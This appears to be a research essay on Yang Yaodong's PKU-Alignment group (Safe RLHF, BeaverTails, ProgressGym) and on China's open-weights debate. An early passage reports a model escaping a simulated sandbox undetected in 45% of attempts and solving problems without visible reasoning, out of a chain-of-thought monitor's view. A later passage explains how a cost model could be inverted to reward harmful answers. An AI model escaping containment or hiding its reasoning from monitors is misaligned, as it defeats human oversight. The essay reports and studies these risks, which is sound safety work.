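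AI is probably helping to speed up capability progress. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's main estimate is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own research work probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

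*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are weakening faster than the institute expected.

One of those properties is that models write down their reasoning, where a monitor can read it. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report. Earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six minutes. In the least secure simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a model can do, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried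 out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The test used a version without safeguards and a monitor that saw only the model's actions, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps.

These results count against a simple version of Yang's claim that greater capability contributes to safety. A model that can reason further without writing anything down may be a better corrector, but it is also harder to check. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as developers scale them up.

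Fifteen years may be a reasonable estimate of how long the research will take. The forum essay *how hard a problem is alignment my opinionated answer* guesses that alignment is 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time, although it also rates the problem as probably easier than the Apollo programme. The plan's weakness is the period before the guarantee is available. Holding capability back until safety catches up would solve this, but it would require enforcing the limit on every leading developer and agreeing on how to measure capability and safety.

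### Which values, and from when?

Verifiable value safety also assumes that human values are a safe target, which Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, disputes. Zhao made the argument in a talk at Tsinghua University in June 2025, and the Chinese news site The Paper published it on 4 July. In the English translation that nfultz (2026) shared online, Zhao warns that aligning AI with human nature and values carries "a risk of human species suicide". Zhao reasons that AI has no selfish genes but could become dangerous by imitating people, who are selfish, greedy and cruel.

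The argument is strongest against obedience, because a system that faithfully carries out its user's intentions will carry out cruel ones too. It is less convincing about language models, because they pick up cruelty and greed in pretraining, before anyone tries to align them. RLHF can make them behave better, because people often approve of better conduct than they practise. A developer who skipped alignment would leave the model closer to the human nature that Zhao fears.

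Other Chinese philosophers want a more equal relationship between people and AI. In *The Paradigm of Ethical Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Xia proposes replacing value alignment with "value symbiosis", based on mutual benefit and mutual recognition. In *Reconstruction of the AI Governance Paradigm*, Sun and Wang warn that AI could start to pass values to people. That danger is real whether or not AI deserves recognition, since a system that talks to millions of people can influence what they believe.

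Yang's group has proposed progress alignment to deal with part of this problem. If developers align AI with the values of one period, and AI then reinforces those values in its users, the period's moral mistakes may become much harder to correct. An AI aligned with the prevailing views of a slave-owning society would have defended slavery. The group therefore built *ProgressGym* (2024) to teach models how values change. It provides nine centuries of historical text and 18 language models that represent different periods, and sets three tasks: keeping up with changing values, predicting the next changes, and managing how people and AI influence each other's values.

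Predicting a moral change does not show that the change is an improvement. A model that extended the political trends of the early 1930s might have predicted more nationalism, and would have been right for several years. Researchers can compare a prediction with what people later believed, but those later beliefs are sometimes wrong. Historical texts also mostly record the views of people who could write, and for much of those nine centuries most people could not.

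Progress alignment is also hard to combine with verifiable value safety, because verification requires a fixed specification and progress alignment assumes that values will keep changing. A developer could fix a few prohibitions, such as the red lines in the Beijing statement, and leave everything else open to revision, but the safety guarantee would then cover only those prohibitions.

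## What open-source safety work is for

A safety method only helps if the people who build AI models use it. Yang's group gives away data, code and trained models under the name PKU-Alignment. Its GitHub page has the motto "Loves Sharing and Open-Source, Making AI Safer."

Yang doesn't explain the reasons for open-sourcing safety work in any known interview or panel remark. Concordia AI's account of the 2024 Shanghai roundtable includes no comment from Yang on open source. The argument for openness at that forum came from Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, who said that transparency leads to better datasets and allows peer review. The only available sources for Yang's reasons are the group's papers and announcements.

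### Stated and likely reasons

The clearest statement is the May 2023 announcement of the group's Beaver project, published by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 as *国内首个可复现的RLHF基准,北大团队开源 PKU-Beaver(2)* (2023). It says that outside researchers knew little about how much data RLHF needs or how to run several rounds of it, and that closed data and models were holding alignment back. The team promised to publish the starting weights, data and settings for each round so that others could repeat the work, and to release the models that score answers so that others could use them to check safety.

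According to the papers, a shared dataset also spares other researchers the expense of labelling data. Ji and colleagues, including Yang, wrote their Chinese survey to teach beginners, and they maintain a website of free tutorials to go with it.

The group may also have motives it doesn't state. A university lab can't train the most capable models, so publishing is one of its few ways to influence the companies that do. Popular releases attract citations, students and funding. And developers who train on the group's data adopt its definition of harm, which includes a category for controversial topics and politics.

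### What the group released

*BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of questions and answers for teaching models what is harmful. The researchers had Alpaca-7B, a small open model, answer questions that people had written to provoke bad answers, several times each. More than 70 annotators checked the answers against 14 categories of harm, then ranked them once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The larger version has 333,963 safety labels for 99,734 distinct question-answer pairs, and 361,903 comparisons for each ranking.

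Others can use the data to train a filter, test a model or run RLHF, but the labels are noisy. Annotators agreed about 82% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 61–62% of the time on which of two answers was more helpful or more harmless, where chance agreement would be 50%. The group also acknowledges that its annotators had similar cultural backgrounds.

Beaver is both training code and a family of models made with it. Anyone with enough computing power can use the code to align their own model. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends Beaver's method, Safe RLHF, to models that handle images.

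Align-Anything is a broader framework for training models on feedback about text, images, audio and video. It comes with about 105,000 instructions in English and as many in Chinese. For example, a developer could use it to align a model that answers questions about a photograph, without writing separate training code for images.

### How Safe RLHF works

Standard RLHF gives each answer one score, so raters have to weigh helpfulness against harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead trains a reward model to score helpfulness and a cost model to score harm, with positive costs for harmful answers and negative costs for safe ones. The language model then learns to maximize its average reward while keeping its average cost below a limit.

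To enforce the limit, training multiplies the cost by a weight, λ, and subtracts the result from the reward. The weight rises when the model's average cost is above the limit, which makes harm count for more, and falls when the average is below it.

Suppose someone asks how to get into a locked flat, and the model can give three answers. Each of the last three columns shows reward − λ × cost:

| Answer | Reward | Cost | λ = 0.2 | λ = 1 | λ = 4 |
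|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lock-picking instructions | 5 | 3 | 4.4 | 2 | −7 |
| Advice on finding a locksmith | 3 | −1 | 3.2 | 4 | 7 |
| Refusal | 0 | −2 | 0.4 | 2 | 8 |

The model gives the instructions when the weight λ is below 0.5, gives the locksmith answer when it is between 0.5 and 3, and refuses when it is above 3. A developer who fixed the weight in advance would have to guess the middle range, whereas Safe RLHF adjusts the weight during training.

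Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B. According to human raters, the share of harmful answers on their test questions fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The raters' preferences also imply that the final model would beat the original about 89% of the time on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. None of the seven fixed weights the group tried did as well as the adjustable one. These are strong results for a small model from 2023, but the group wrote many of the test questions itself, and the method covered single questions, not longer conversations.

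A limit on the average cost also leaves a loophole. If the limit is zero, the model in the example can give the full instructions a quarter of the time and recommend a locksmith otherwise. The safe answers offset the dangerous ones, so its average cost is 0.25 × 3 − 0.75 × 1 = 0, which is within the limit, while its average reward rises from 3 to 3.5. Lowering the limit to −1 removes the incentive here, since the best policy is then to recommend the locksmith every time, but a developer would have to know how far to lower it.

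Later researchers have worked on these weaknesses. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) builds on Safe RLHF and points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that the trained model will meet its limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

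### How influential the releases have been

Those follow-up papers are good evidence that the group has influenced research. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) went further, reusing 10,000 BeaverTails examples and using the group's published reward and cost models as its standard of correctness. This is the kind of reuse the group hoped for in its 2023 announcement. Yang also correctly says in his slide deck that Safe RLHF was a spotlight paper at ICLR 2024, a leading machine-learning conference.

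The deck's claim that Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3 adopted the same design is much weaker. Meta did train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, according to *Llama 2* (2023). But Dai and colleagues themselves contrast Llama 2 with Safe RLHF, because someone had to set the balance between Llama 2's two scores by hand. Meta is also unlikely to have taken the idea from Beaver, since Llama 2 came out two months after the Beaver announcement, and Meta had by then collected 1.4 million comparisons of its own. The claim is even weaker for Llama 3.1, which Meta trained with DPO, a method without Safe RLHF's adjustable weight.

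The deck also cites download counts. On Hugging Face, PKU-Alignment's *Towards Safety Alignment of Text2Video Generation* lists 157,000 downloads for PKU-SafeRLHF, the successor to BeaverTails, without giving a period. None of the other datasets shown there has more than 705, and the main Align-Anything instruction set has 31. A program that fetches the data every time it runs can add many downloads for a single user, so the download count is a poor measure of how many people use the data. On GitHub, 118 users had copied the Safe RLHF code to work on it by January 2025, according to an archived PKU-Alignment page, and 133 had done so by July 2026.

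The dataset's advertised size also needs careful reading. The May 2023 announcement described a million entries, but the team released 10,000 and offered the rest on application. Two months later, the BeaverTails paper gave a million comparisons as its next goal. *PKU-SafeRLHF*, by Ji, Hong and colleagues, reports 265,000 question-answer pairs and 166,800 preferences in the successor dataset.

The best sign of commercial influence is Yang's work with the Chinese AI company Baichuan on its Baichuan2 model. A Borong Zhang, apparently the student of that name on the Beaver team, co-wrote the model's technical report. This makes the collaboration credible, but it doesn't show that Baichuan used Safe RLHF or that the method made its models safer.

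The licences may have limited commercial use. Companies can use the Beaver code, but the BeaverTails data and the Beaver reward model are for non-commercial purposes only. The reward model is listed in PaddleNLP's *beaver-7b-v1.0-reward*, part of the documentation for a Chinese language-model toolkit. A company would need separate permission to train a product on either the data or the model. This restriction is odd if the releases are meant to make widely used models safer, although it makes sense for a project aimed at academics.

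### Sharing tools and sharing models

Elasticity creates a problem for open weights, because even if a developer uses Safe RLHF perfectly, someone else could retrain away the published model's safeguards. Safe RLHF itself is still worth publishing, since developers who keep their models' weights private can use the method, and their users benefit.

Safety tools carry some risk. More than half the labels in BeaverTails mark an answer as unsafe, and someone could use a cost model that detects harm to train another model to produce it. In the lock example with λ = 1, adding the cost instead of subtracting it would give the full instructions a score of 8 and the refusal a score of −2. Dai and colleagues warn of this kind of misuse. But the harmful answers came from a weak model that was already public, so the data probably gives an attacker little new knowledge. Sharing tools like these is much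 easier to defend than sharing a highly capable model.

The best argument for publishing capable models is that outsiders can study them properly. Ji and colleagues could test elasticity only because Meta, Google and Alibaba had published weights for them to retrain. A company that keeps its weights private could give selected researchers access, but it would then decide who gets to criticise its models. Open weights also let people with less money adapt a model to their language or run it without sending private data to a company. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025) similarly argues that openness lets many more people use, debug and learn from models, while accepting that these benefits aren't automatic.

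The argument for restriction is that nobody can recall a published model. If a company finds a dangerous flaw in a model it runs on its own servers, it can fix the flaw or block the users who exploit it. Once the weights are public, old copies remain in use. One skilled person can remove the safeguards and share the result, so other attackers don't need to know how to retrain a model. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) therefore proposes releasing models in tiers, and fully opening them only where credible evidence shows that developers can control the risks. Safeguards that survive retraining would weaken the case for restriction, but Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that critics say current versions are either too easy to get around or damage useful abilities.

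### The Chinese debate in 2026

This dispute became more urgent in China in July 2026, when Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a prominent coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). The next day, Xi Jinping urged the World AI Conference to encourage open source and warned in the same speech about the pace of AI.

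Chinese policy has so far favoured release. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* infers that officials did not see open distribution of Kimi K3 or two other leading Chinese models as an unacceptable risk, and notes that such releases have spread Chinese technology and may win goodwill abroad. These benefits give a government reason to favour open weights, but they are unrelated to whether open weights are safe.

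Concern about safety has grown at the same time. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a framework from China's most influential AI standards body showed increasing worry about the abuse of open models. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* predicts that China may introduce different rules for different tiers of model. Concordia AI concluded in October that new Chinese export controls did not mean the end of open weights.

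Tiers would fit well with the safety cases Yang endorsed in Venice. A safety case for an open-weight model would have to cover the retrained versions other people might produce, and the elasticity results suggest that few developers could make such a case today. Small research models like Beaver would pass easily because they can do so little harm.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most useful evidence for safety tools would be adoption by the companies whose models people use. Researchers could count how many developers name BeaverTails or Safe RLHF in their training reports, then ask those developers to train a model both with and without the tool. A clear improvement in widely used models would support Yang's approach far better than download counts do. If almost nobody outside universities used the tools, the releases would still be valuable for research but would do little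 to protect the public.

The relevant risk of releasing open weights is the harm it makes possible beyond what people could already do with older models, search engines and closed services. Evaluators could remove a model's safeguards before release and measure how much the model then helps people with dangerous tasks. They could also track which safety problems outsiders find only because they have the weights, and whether developers fix them in later models. Staged releases, such as the one Concordia AI reported for the Chinese model GLM-5.3 in September 2026, let developers run such tests while they can still keep the weights private.
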